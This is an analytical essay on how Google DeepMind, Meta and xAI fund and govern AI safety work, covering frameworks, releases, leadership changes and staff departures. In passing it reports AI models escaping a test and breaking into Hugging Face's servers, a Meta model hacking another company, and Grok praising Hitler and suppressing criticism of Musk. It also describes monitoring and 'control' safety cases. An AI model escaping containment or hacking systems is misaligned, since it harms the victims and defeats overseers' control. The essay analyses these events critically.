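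In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT launched, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. Hassabis took charge of the combined lab and gained many more researchers. But the lab now had to build Gemini, the family of models behind Google's AI products, in competition with OpenAI. The merger also ended any realistic hope of independence for DeepMind, since Google could hardly spin off the group that made its most important new product.

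### Hassabis steps aside

Hassabis's discretion shrank further after that. In 2025 Pichai gave Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, a second post as Google's chief AI architect, responsible for putting Gemini into the company's products. Four people told Reuters that some DeepMind leaders then lost influence (*Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, The Indian Express). In April 2026, as Anthropic previewed its powerful Mythos model, Brin urged hundreds of the lab's employees to move faster. By August the next flagship Gemini model was two months late. Google held it back because it trailed rivals in areas such as coding, so the delay doesn't count as safety investment.

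On 5 August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive. He became chairman of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, with few people reporting to him, according to The Indian Express' *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu took over as a senior vice president who reports to Pichai, without the title of chief executive.

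It is unclear whether Google pushed Hassabis out. He wrote to his staff that AGI was close and that he wanted time for the bigger picture, and Pichai said that he and Hassabis had long discussed such a role. But the people who spoke to Reuters tied the reorganisation to Google's commercial strategy and its drive for a better model. One source, who expected Kavukcuoglu to steer Gemini towards products, said that leaders of Google's cloud business were pleased. Kavukcuoglu told staff in a memo that the lab's mission to build AI responsibly had not changed and that the lab had to operate with "absolute intention and velocity", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

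Alphabet's shares fell about 4% that day, so shareholders don't seem to have been eager for Hassabis to leave, but the fall is hard to interpret because Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and one of its most admired engineers, announced his departure at the same time. Dean left to start a public benefit corporation, and told the *New York Times* that his team might now make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interests. He had spent 27 years at Google, so his view that a listed company limits such decisions deserves some weight, although he was also promoting a new venture.

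### How long Google's profits protected research

Google's profits protected DeepMind's long-term research for years. The lab's best-known system, AlphaFold, predicts the shape of a protein in minutes, where older methods could take years. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a Nobel Prize for it in 2024. Three people told Reuters that Hassabis had made a Nobel Prize a business objective for DeepMind, and insiders said he worked against some projects that could have brought Google revenue. His allies at Google deny that he neglected the business. Hassabis still had a lot of freedom for someone who had sold his company. The head of a venture-funded lab, who has to impress investors every year or two, would have struggled to run a lab this way.

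The lab kept this freedom only while Google's position was secure. Once OpenAI and Anthropic threatened that position, Google put the lab to work on Gemini, and in 2026 it disbanded the AlphaFold team, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026). A parent company may redirect its lab when competitors pull ahead, so a team doing safety research that needs ten years of steady support could also be disbanded.

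A shortage of money can't explain these decisions. Engadget also reports that Google plans to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, of which it paid $10 billion in April 2026. The full $40 billion is about 60 times what Google reportedly paid for DeepMind. Good researchers were scarcer than money. Jumper left for Anthropic in the summer of 2026, and Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini, left for OpenAI. Because Google has plenty of money but too few of the best researchers, safety research will compete with Gemini mainly for researchers.

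### The safety teams and their research

Google DeepMind has not said how many of its staff work on safety. Its AGI safety and alignment team reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. The team therefore nearly doubled in about twenty months, while Google was pressing the lab hardest to catch up with ChatGPT. Commercial pressure evidently did not stop the lab from hiring safety researchers. But the rest of the lab was growing too, so the figures don't show whether safety's share of the staff rose.

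The most recent headcount is for a separate group, AI Responsibility, which had about 90 people in August 2026. It tests Google's models for risks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*).

In April 2025, two months after Pichai's speech in Paris, the lab's safety researchers published a long agenda for preventing civilisation-scale harm from AGI, which they defined as a system roughly as capable as the top 1% of skilled adults. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, they identified four kinds of risk: people misusing AI, systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend (misalignment), systems causing harm by mistake, and harm arising from the wider structure of interactions between people and AI systems. The agenda concentrates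 on misuse and misalignment.

To prevent misuse, the researchers want to find dangerous capabilities early, then restrict who can use them, monitor their use, and protect the model's files from theft. For misalignment, they propose "two lines of defense". Developers first try to train the model to behave as intended, then add monitoring and security to limit the damage if the training fails.

Before releasing a model, the lab would make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. It could argue that the model is not capable of the harm in question (an "inability" case) or that the safeguards would catch the model if it misbehaved (a "control" case). For a weak model, the inability case is easier to make, but it becomes harder to sustain as models improve, so the plan will come to depend on monitoring that works against very capable systems.

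The Future of Life Institute nevertheless found no explicit strategy at Google DeepMind or any of its rivals for ensuring that AGI stays under control. Google DeepMind's agenda was detailed, but it described work still to be done, and its researchers could not yet show that the safeguards would hold.

Customers may pay for protection against misuse, but they were hardly asking for plans to contain an AGI. The agenda most likely exists because people inside the lab, including Legg and Hassabis, thought it mattered and had enough discretion to fund it. Belief therefore explains the lab's safety research quite well, even though the parent company's own leaders seldom mention extreme risk.

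### The safety framework

The lab's Frontier Safety Framework turns part of this thinking into company policy. A September 2025 revision added harmful manipulation to the list of risks, expanded the section on misalignment, and extended the safeguards to large-scale use inside Google. An earlier version contained a pause commitment, which the Future of Life Institute regards as effectively void.

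Google changed the framework again in September 2026, raising security to "level 2+" for three types of dangerous capability, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). It also added lower tiers for weapons of mass destruction and misalignment, so that it starts tracking models before they reach a red line. The security levels are based on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. Level 2 should stop opportunistic professional hackers, and level 5 should stop the most capable states. Level 2+ would be unlikely to keep out a determined foreign intelligence agency.

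The revision came less than two months after Hassabis stepped aside, so the framework has outlasted his time in charge. It is too early to say whether Google will follow it as closely under Kavukcuoglu.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

Google's product schedule conflicted with its promises about disclosure in spring 2025. On 25 March, the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's limits and safety test results. Google had promised the US government in 2023 that it would publish reports on its significant new models. It published the card about three weeks later, and critics said it lacked detail.

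Google answered that the March version was an experimental release meant to gather feedback, and that it had tested the model for safety before letting people use it. The testing claim may well be true, in which case Google was at fault for its disclosure and had not necessarily skimped on safety work. But "experimental" is a weak excuse, because Google opened the model to people without a paid subscription within days, and a flaw that the report would have revealed could have harmed them just as easily. Hassabis was still chief executive at the time, so he either accepted the delay or could not prevent it.

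Google was much more careful with Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026. It announced the model on 30 September but withheld it from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The US government would get access first, and Google would collect feedback from testers before a wider release. Kavukcuoglu said that introducing such advanced capabilities safely required a gradual approach, according to the Slovenian news report *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*. On 13 October, Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), an account of its safety work on the model.

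This restraint meant that Google gave up early sales of its best model, even though it was months behind its rivals and needed a success. Hassabis's personal conviction is a weaker explanation for the restraint because he no longer ran the lab, although he was still its chairman.

Google had other reasons to be careful that autumn. In July OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Security experts feared attacks on banks and hospitals. Anthropic had already limited access to Mythos, and Pichai had signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House the day before the announcement. Google could have made the same decision simply to protect its reputation. A profitable company also takes the risk of a cyberattack seriously without prompting from a worried lab head, because the victims could be its own customers.

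### Who can stop a release

Pichai and Kavukcuoglu were willing to hold Argon back. It would be a harder case if they wanted to release a model that the lab's safety staff thought too dangerous. Google DeepMind ranks behind Anthropic and OpenAI in the AI Safety Index, whose reviewers criticised the lab's lack of clear decision-making authority. The Future of Life Institute writes that it "remains unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership". It recommends that the lab appoint an executive risk officer and submit to an independent audit.

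The gap has mattered more since August. Hassabis was an executive too, so he was never an independent check, but he had a Nobel Prize, a public record of warnings and a long history of resisting Google's commercial demands. Kavukcuoglu is responsible for delivering Gemini and answers to Pichai. Nobody outside Google knows who could overrule him if he chose to meet a deadline despite a worrying test result.

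In September, Google also moved the AI Responsibility team from DeepMind to Global Affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. Employees worried that the team would lose some of its independence and its ability to spot risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Google said it wanted to bring its safety and responsibility teams together to give them more influence on its models and products. Helen King, the vice president who leads the team, promised that it would keep its staff numbers, computing resources and access to DeepMind, and continue publishing research, as Darth Sahara reported.

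Moving the people who test a model away from the people who want to ship it may make it easier for testers to object, because their boss no longer depends on Gemini's release date. But the team's new managers in Global Affairs also have a reason to prefer good results, because they have to persuade governments to trust Google's AI and an alarming result would make that harder.

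## Meta, a profitable company with a sceptical chief executive

Unlike Google DeepMind, Meta had no one at the top who worried about extreme risks from AI. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has doubted the danger for at least a decade, and Yann LeCun, for years its chief AI scientist, ridiculed the idea. Meta pays for its AI out of advertising profits, so its lab is parent-funded, as DeepMind is. That makes Meta the clearest test of whether ample profits lead to safety investment when the leader doubts the danger.

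### What Zuckerberg and LeCun have said

Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical". Two years earlier he had invited Elon Musk to a meeting, hoping to get him to tone down his warnings. Cade Metz describes the meeting in his book *Genius Makers* and writes that Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. Sceptical leaders have business reasons for what they say, just as worried ones do, so Zuckerberg's doubts are no better evidence of sincere belief than Amodei's warnings.

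In April 2024 Zuckerberg claimed more narrowly that nothing Meta or others would work on in the next year was close to posing an existential risk. Someone could agree with that and still expect serious danger within ten years. According to the Future of Life Institute, he also said in 2024 that it made sense to worry about bioweapons, but he classed deception by AI systems as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks". He worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having the strongest AI.

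LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks, went further. In 2024 he called concern about existential risk "complete B.S.", according to the Future of Life Institute. He argued that it made no sense to worry about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until someone had at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. Cats do understand their physical surroundings in ways that language models don't. But his argument works only if a system must match animals at everything before it becomes dangerous, and the models that broke into companies' computer systems in summer 2026 didn't need a cat's abilities.

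In an essay published on 10 August 2026, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg listed human control over superintelligence among the concerns Meta was working on, but he was surprised that the talk from many AI developers was "so filled with doom". In October he told the *Financial Times* that AI could be "engineered with normal guardrails" and declined to put a number on the chance of catastrophe, according to The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026). Over ten years he has gone from calling the fear hysterical to treating control as an ordinary engineering problem.

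### Why his views carry so much weight

Zuckerberg holds nearly all of Meta's shares that carry ten votes each, which gives him roughly 60% of the votes although he owns only about an eighth of the company. Shareholders elect the directors, and only the directors could dismiss him, so in practice nobody can. He has more discretion than either Pichai or Anthropic's founders. He could refuse to fund work to prevent a disaster he doesn't believe in, or start funding it if he changed his mind, and neither his colleagues nor Meta's investors could overrule him.

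Investors can't forbid Zuckerberg's choices, but they can make some of them harder. In May 2026 Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, after Wall Street pressed it to justify its spending on data centres and chips, according to The Irish Times. A falling share price also makes it harder to pay star researchers in shares.

In August Zuckerberg offered to give up a little of this power. Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for new models and review whether each release met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence* stressed that the decision would no longer be his own. The offer addresses a complaint from the AI Safety Index's reviewers that Meta's safety framework gave the board no power over releases.

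But Zuckerberg's votes decide who sits on the board, so directors who blocked an important model would need his support to keep their seats. The arrangement may still have some value, because directors have legal duties and reputations to protect, and a chief executive who overrode a written safety objection would find that decision hard to defend in court if the model then caused harm.

### What Meta has spent and built

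Meta said in July 2026 that its AI-related investments could reach $145 billion that year, according to Daily Sabah's *Meta claims reaching AI 'frontier' with release of 2 new models*. That figure does not show how much goes to safety, but about 1% of it would cover what Anthropic's safety computing probably costs, which is between $1.2 billion and $1.9 billion a year.

Meta does not publish what it spends on safety, so the evidence of its investment comes from its teams, policies and tests. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI products.

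Meta's first safety framework, the Frontier AI Framework, followed from the commitments that it and other companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Meta applied the framework to its most advanced future models and aimed to keep the risk of catastrophic outcomes "within tolerable levels". Version 1.1, from 2025, included a pause commitment that Meta has since weakened.

In April 2026, Meta replaced it with a longer policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Meta presented the section on loss of control as new. Under the framework, Meta first assesses what a model could do without safeguards. If the model reaches the "high risk" threshold in any of the three areas, Meta adds safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and releases the model once it judges that risk to be "moderate or lower".

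Muse Spark 1.1, a model from July 2026, reached the high-risk threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta (2026) released it after concluding that the safeguards had reduced the risk enough. The company's own preparedness, alignment and security teams wrote the report. They had to identify the danger, and then they or their colleagues had to certify that it was under control, without an outside auditor.

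The index's reviewers praised the framework's "strong threat modeling", which means working out step by step how someone could cause a disaster. They were less impressed with its coverage of chemical and biological risks, and they objected that Meta does not disclose its thresholds. Without those, outsiders can't tell how dangerous a model must be before safeguards become compulsory.

Meta also pays bug bounties to outsiders who find flaws in its systems, including those related to catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute lists the bounties and the more detailed framework as Meta's main signs of progress. Bounties are cheap because Meta pays only for results, but they bring in people who have no stake in launching on schedule.

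Meta has less visible research on controlling future AI. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the remaining catastrophic risk of its April model acceptable, but testing its own product is different from researching how to control much stronger systems. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta had no strategy for existential safety. Its reviewers gave Meta an F in that area and Google DeepMind a D, but noted that Meta had begun to engage with the subject.

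Under a sceptical chief executive, Meta has used its profits to fund some safety work, most of it close to the products it ships. Although Meta is about as wealthy as Google, it has published no equivalent of Google DeepMind's long agenda for preventing harm from AGI.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, an open model, which anyone could download and modify. It fell short of expectations. Two months later, Meta invested $14 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer and head of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs.

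On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter on "personal superintelligence", his term for a very capable assistant for every individual. He wrote that Meta would have to be rigorous about the risks and "careful" about what it chose to open source, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute. A year earlier, he had argued that open models were inherently safer than closed ones. LeCun left at the end of 2025 to start his own company.

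Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's group, as a closed model in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the group had spent nine months rebuilding Meta's methods and that the model had gone through extensive safety testing under the new framework.

Meta then rose from sixth place to fourth in the AI Safety Index and was the only company whose grade improved. The change in rank overstates the improvement, because xAI fell from fourth to seventh, which would have moved Meta up a place even if its grade had stayed the same. But the reviewers found that Meta was testing its models more, internally and with outsiders, so the better grade reflects some real work.

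Zuckerberg said on 15 September 2026 that Meta had held Muse back for several months to work on safety and security. The delayed product was a personal agent, an app that carries out tasks such as shopping and booking travel, although some reports, including ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), described Muse as an AI model. The app connects to people's email, calendars, health data and payment accounts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision*, so a security hole could expose a great deal of private information.

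The delay probably cost Meta a good deal of revenue. Muse became the most downloaded app in the United States soon after its launch in early September, and every month of waiting gave rivals a chance to launch first. The lost revenue therefore counts as safety investment, but the investment was in privacy and security and had little bearing on catastrophic risk. Zuckerberg told an interviewer that he had wanted "a better product for people", and a company with no concern about extinction risk could have made the same decision.

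Daily Sabah cites a *New York Times* report that Zuckerberg sped up the launch of Muse because Instinct, a rival start-up, was becoming popular. He may well have delayed it for months out of caution and then hurried at the end. After the launch, a small number of users accused Muse of accessing or sharing private information without permission.

### Beliefs, personnel or outside pressure

Meta's money came from advertising throughout these two years, and Zuckerberg's votes did not change either. Something else must explain the extra safety work.

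Zuckerberg's beliefs are the weakest candidate for explaining why Meta's safety work expanded, because he remained unconvinced while it did. The July 2025 letter came before the new framework and reads like a genuine change in his views, but his later statements don't continue in that direction. He published his essay against "doom" four months after Meta added loss of control to its framework.

Meta's retreat from open models is also weak evidence about his beliefs. In August 2026 the company released the small model Muse Glimmer openly and promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2. In October it kept its most powerful model, Muse Wonder, closed and charged up to $200 a month for the premium version. A leader who had come to fear misuse would keep the strongest models closed, but so would one who wanted to charge for them.

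Changes in personnel fit the dates better. Wang arrived ten months before the framework and built a new organisation, whose staff wrote the safety reports. His old company, Scale AI, also had experience in safety testing. Its researchers worked with academics to develop PropensityBench, a tool that puts models into high-stakes scenarios, and Meta used it to test Muse Spark, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. LeCun, the most senior opponent of planning for loss of control, left a few months before Meta put such planning into a policy.

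However, Zuckerberg hired Wang to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and better safety testing may have been a by-product of recruiting from the wider AI industry, where such tests were already normal. Hale (2026), in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, reported in late June that Dawn Song, a computer security researcher, had become head of AI research. Her appointment came too late to affect the framework, which was by then two months old, or the index, which had stopped collecting evidence.

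Outside pressure best explains Meta's safety framework. Meta tied the first version to a promise it had made at a government summit, when Zuckerberg and LeCun were both openly dismissive. The second followed SB 53, a Californian law that took effect in January 2026 and requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. Meta's three risk areas closely match three of the risks in the law's definition of catastrophic risk: help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI acting without real human oversight, and AI that evades its developer's control.

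The European Union's rules seem to have had less influence on the framework's content. In 2025 Meta declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, although the law behind the code still applies to it. The code also covers harmful manipulation, which is not among the three areas in Meta's framework. The index's reviewers noticed that Meta had not tested for it. The framework's expansion went no further than Californian law, which would be an odd coincidence if Meta had acted mainly out of conviction.

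Lawsuits are a more plausible cause of the Muse delay than of the framework. The Future of Life Institute mentions a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states about child protection and social media addiction. These cases showed Meta how much it can cost to release a consumer product that harms people, though they had nothing to do with bioweapons or rogue AI. Zuckerberg has said that liability gives labs a strong reason to be careful.

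In early August, days before Zuckerberg published his essay, one of Meta's own models hacked another company, as Chan and Ortutay reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026). The hack came four months after the framework and two months after the index's cut-off for evidence, so it cannot explain either. It probably didn't start the Muse delay, because Zuckerberg says a good version existed a few months before the September launch. It may have prolonged the delay, and it may have prompted him to offer the board a say over releases, which he announced within days of the hack.

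### Meta's defence

Zuckerberg's answer to the charge of neglect, as he told Axios, is that he worries more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others raise. On this view, the worst outcome is a single company, government or AI system with power that nobody can check, and the best protection is to give everyone access to strong AI. Spending money to perfect one tightly controlled system would then do little for safety and might make the world more dangerous.

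His essay illustrates this with lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everybody had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but giving everybody one would help the owners of every system find and fix their weaknesses first. He notes that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people can inspect it, and that Hugging Face used open models to repair its systems after the July attack.

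The argument is fairly good for software, which defenders can repair quickly once they know about a flaw, but much weaker for biology. A person who learns how to build a dangerous virus needs to succeed only once, and vaccines would take time to make and distribute even if an AI designed them in an afternoon. Zuckerberg replies that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. That may be because making them was difficult, and a very capable model would remove that difficulty.

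A company also can't monitor, restrict or recall an open model after releasing it, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* points out. If Zuckerberg is wrong about biology, Meta won't be able to correct the mistake. A balance of power among people also doesn't help much if the AI systems themselves stop following instructions. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, pointed to the recent break-ins and asked how Meta or anyone else could control something far more capable.

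Zuckerberg makes a better case on some practical measures. He has proposed that labs give the government partly trained copies of new models, so that its engineers can look for dangers and repair critical systems before the public gets access. He also says that Meta uses independent evaluators in several areas because they improve its work. He says the company has committed most of its computing power to serving people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself. Using less computing power for self-improving AI would slow the development that worries his critics most.

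These promises are hard to check. Meta chooses which areas the evaluators see, whereas Anthropic has offered them much wider access. A company with more than 3.6 billion daily users would need enormous computing power to serve them, regardless of its views on safety. In October, Zuckerberg said that Meta's model development would probably go "quite a bit faster from here".

Zuckerberg's worry about concentrated power looks sincere, because he was expressing it in 2024, before most of the incidents and regulations that make it convenient now. It is also a coherent reason for spending little on extreme risks. But if his view of the risks fully explained Meta's safety spending, the company should do well on the everyday harms that he says deserve more attention. The index's reviewers gave Meta a D- for current harms, lower than the C- of the Chinese labs Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and one called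 it "notorious for kids’ safety issues". They also criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent, which discourages employees from reporting the harms that Zuckerberg takes seriously.

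## xAI, whose owner warns of AI risk while its safety work is thin

xAI makes the chatbot Grok, and like Meta it has published little on preventing extreme harm from AI. People often group the two companies as sceptics for that reason, but their leaders disagree about the danger. Elon Musk, who founded xAI in 2023 and controls it, was warning that AI could destroy humanity years before he owned a lab. If belief in the danger were enough to produce safety investment, xAI should be among the leaders of the AI Safety Index, where it has an F.

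### Musk's warnings

In October 2014 Musk told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. A few months later he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on AI safety. That was a small sum for a billionaire, but hardly anyone was funding the subject at the time. He helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly because he feared Google would control the technology after buying DeepMind. In 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10% to 20%.

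Musk signed the institute's March 2023 open letter, which asked labs for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. He had registered xAI in Nevada about two weeks earlier. A pause would have held back his rivals but barely affected xAI, which had no model yet.

Musk's support for California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 is better evidence of conviction, because the bill would have applied to xAI too. In September 2026, when Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Musk posted "Dario is right" without committing xAI to anything.

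Musk has sometimes sounded resigned about AI risk. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Someone who feels this way can believe in the danger and still have little desire to pay to prevent it.

### The theory that a truthful AI is a safe one

Musk's own answer to the danger is to build an AI that seeks the truth. He argued in a television interview in April 2023 that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because humans are an interesting part of it. He also thinks developers who train a model to avoid unwelcome facts are teaching it to deceive. "The danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly," he wrote in December 2022. He likes to cite HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew after receiving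 orders to hide the purpose of their mission.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and now xAI's owner, has adopted the idea. Its stock-market listing prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), defines truth seeking as "the active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality".

Part of this theory is sound. Developers can't oversee a model that lies to them, and other labs also study deception. But a model can describe the world accurately and still pursue goals that harm people. Being interesting is also poor protection, since biologists kill many of the mice they study. And truthfulness doesn't prevent misuse, because someone who wants to make a nerve agent needs accurate instructions.

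xAI has not followed the theory very carefully either. In February 2025 Grok blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, and xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee, according to Fortune's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). One employee may well have been responsible. But a company that relies on truthfulness for safety should have had somebody check the change before it reached the public.

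### A risk framework with nobody in charge

xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025, missed its own deadline for the final version in May, and finished it on 20 August. The framework has some merit. It sets numerical thresholds for a few critical risks, which are rare in the industry, and commits xAI to shutting a system down completely in an emergency. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found some of its threat modelling useful and gave xAI a D for this part of the index, slightly above the Chinese labs and Mistral, which have no frameworks of their own.

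The reviewers objected mainly that nobody has clear authority to make decisions under the framework, and that no advisory, audit or oversight body checks those decisions. No procedure connects a breached threshold to the decision to release a model, so the reviewers called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

xAI's framework sets a limit on lying that is very lenient for a company devoted to truth. It allows xAI to release a model that lies in just under half of cases on MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict what it otherwise treats as true.

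Grok 4 came out on 9 July 2025 without a model card. xAI published one six weeks later; Google had taken half as long with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The day before the launch, the version of Grok on X, Musk's social network, had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and removed an instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, but did not postpone Grok 4.

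The index's reviewers saw "gaping holes" in xAI's testing. They found no data on whether its models could carry out AI research. They also judged that xAI had made only weak attempts to draw out the models' full abilities, which can make a dangerous model look harmless.

### The Grok image scandal

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to undress others in photographs without their consent. Users made more than a million sexualised images, including deepfakes of real women and minors, according to AI News' *Is safety dead at xAI* (2026). X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, which did little to help the victims, and later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors made by Grok.

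xAI could have prevented this before the launch without a research breakthrough or much money. Other companies' image tools already refused most such requests, and X added its own restrictions within weeks, after governments started to investigate. Launching without those restrictions was therefore a choice about the product.

### What former employees have said

In February 2026, the month SpaceX bought xAI, at least 11 engineers and two co-founders announced their departures in one week, AI News reported. One of the co-founders, Jimmy Ba, had led research and safety, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Norman Mu, who had led the safety team, left in the same period. He wrote that the team had produced the company's first risk framework, its first model cards and several rounds of safety training, so xAI had at least some safety staff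 in 2025.

"Safety is a dead org at xAI," a former employee told The Verge, a technology news site, in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*. Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that another former employee told The Verge there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk was pushing for a less restrained model because he saw safety measures as a kind of censorship.

Both sources were anonymous and may have left on bad terms. Musk said on X that some of the departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. He responded to the criticism about safety by saying that safety was everyone's job and that a separate department would have no real power.

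Musk's answer is somewhat persuasive, because a safety team that can't stop a release may accomplish little. Making everyone responsible for safety can also work for rockets, because they fail visibly in tests and engineers can see what to fix. A model that helps someone build a weapon may not fail visibly, and employees with a launch date to meet have little reason to look for the problem.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says he repeatedly told his supervisors that the company was neglecting safety, and that it fired him in September 2025 before he could present his concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). He worried that Grok would encourage discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction (Сизов, *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*, 2026). If his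 account is true, xAI fired him within weeks of publishing a framework in which it told staff they could report imminent threats to public safety to the government.

Kim's claims are allegations in a lawsuit he filed days before SpaceX's listing, when publicity would hurt the company most. He now heads a think tank on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). That suggests his concern is real, though it also gives him a professional interest in the dispute.

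By March only two of Musk's eleven co-founders were still at xAI, and he said he was rebuilding the company from its foundations, according to El Colombiano's *Tras salida de socios, Elon Musk admite que “no construyó bien”*.

In its summer index, the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, nor any ongoing engagement with existential safety. For the first time since the index began, xAI had also not returned the institute's survey, which asks about safety teams and would have let it describe any it had. The institute's finding alone could reflect secrecy, but the former employees' accounts make it more likely that very little of the team was left.

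### From private investors to SpaceX

xAI started out as a venture-funded lab. It raised $6 billion from private investors in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December. It was originally a public benefit corporation, but it had given up that status by May 2024. In March 2025 it bought X. Investors put in another $20 billion in January 2026, in the middle of the image scandal, so they evidently did not regard weak safeguards as a reason to stay away.

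SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026 and listed on the stock market in June. xAI is now nominally funded by its parent company, like Google DeepMind, but SpaceX did not make enough profit to fund it. The prospectus gives these figures, in millions of dollars. SpaceX restated the 2025 accounts as if it had already owned xAI, and its AI segment includes X.

| Segment | Operating result, 2025 | Capital spending, 2025 | Operating result, January–March 2026 | Capital spending, January–March 2026 |
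|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | −657 | 3,832 | −662 | 1,052 |
| Connectivity, mainly Starlink internet | 4,423 | 4,178 | 1,188 | 1,332 |
| AI | −6,355 | 12,727 | −2,469 | 7,723 |
| Whole company | −2,589 | 20,737 | −1,943 | 10,107 |

Without AI, SpaceX would have made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion in 2025, less than a third of its capital spending on AI. In the first quarter of 2026, its other two segments made about $0.5 billion, and capital spending on AI was fifteen times that. SpaceX borrowed to fill some of the gap and owed $29.1 billion by the end of March. xAI therefore still depended on outside money after the takeover, although it had a profitable satellite business behind it.

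Musk kept control despite needing outside money. SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, and he holds most of their votes. This gives him about as much discretion as Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta. A safety team would cost very little next to $12.7 billion of capital spending, and no shareholder could have stopped Musk from hiring one.

### What SpaceX told investors about AI safety

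In its prospectus, SpaceX invokes existential risk mainly as a reason for people to settle other planets, saying it does not want humans to "have the same fate as dinosaurs". When it describes its hopes for AI, it contrasts a future of human flourishing with one of resource depletion and instability on Earth, and proposes data centres in space as the remedy. That pitch does not mention the chief executive's earlier estimate of up to a 20% chance that AI will end humanity.

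SpaceX was more open in the prospectus about legal trouble. It warned that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes might be "more irreverent and harsher than our standard offerings", as quoted in PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. It also said xAI could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images, as Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters in April 2026. It listed the AI laws of the European Union, California and New York as risks to the business, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

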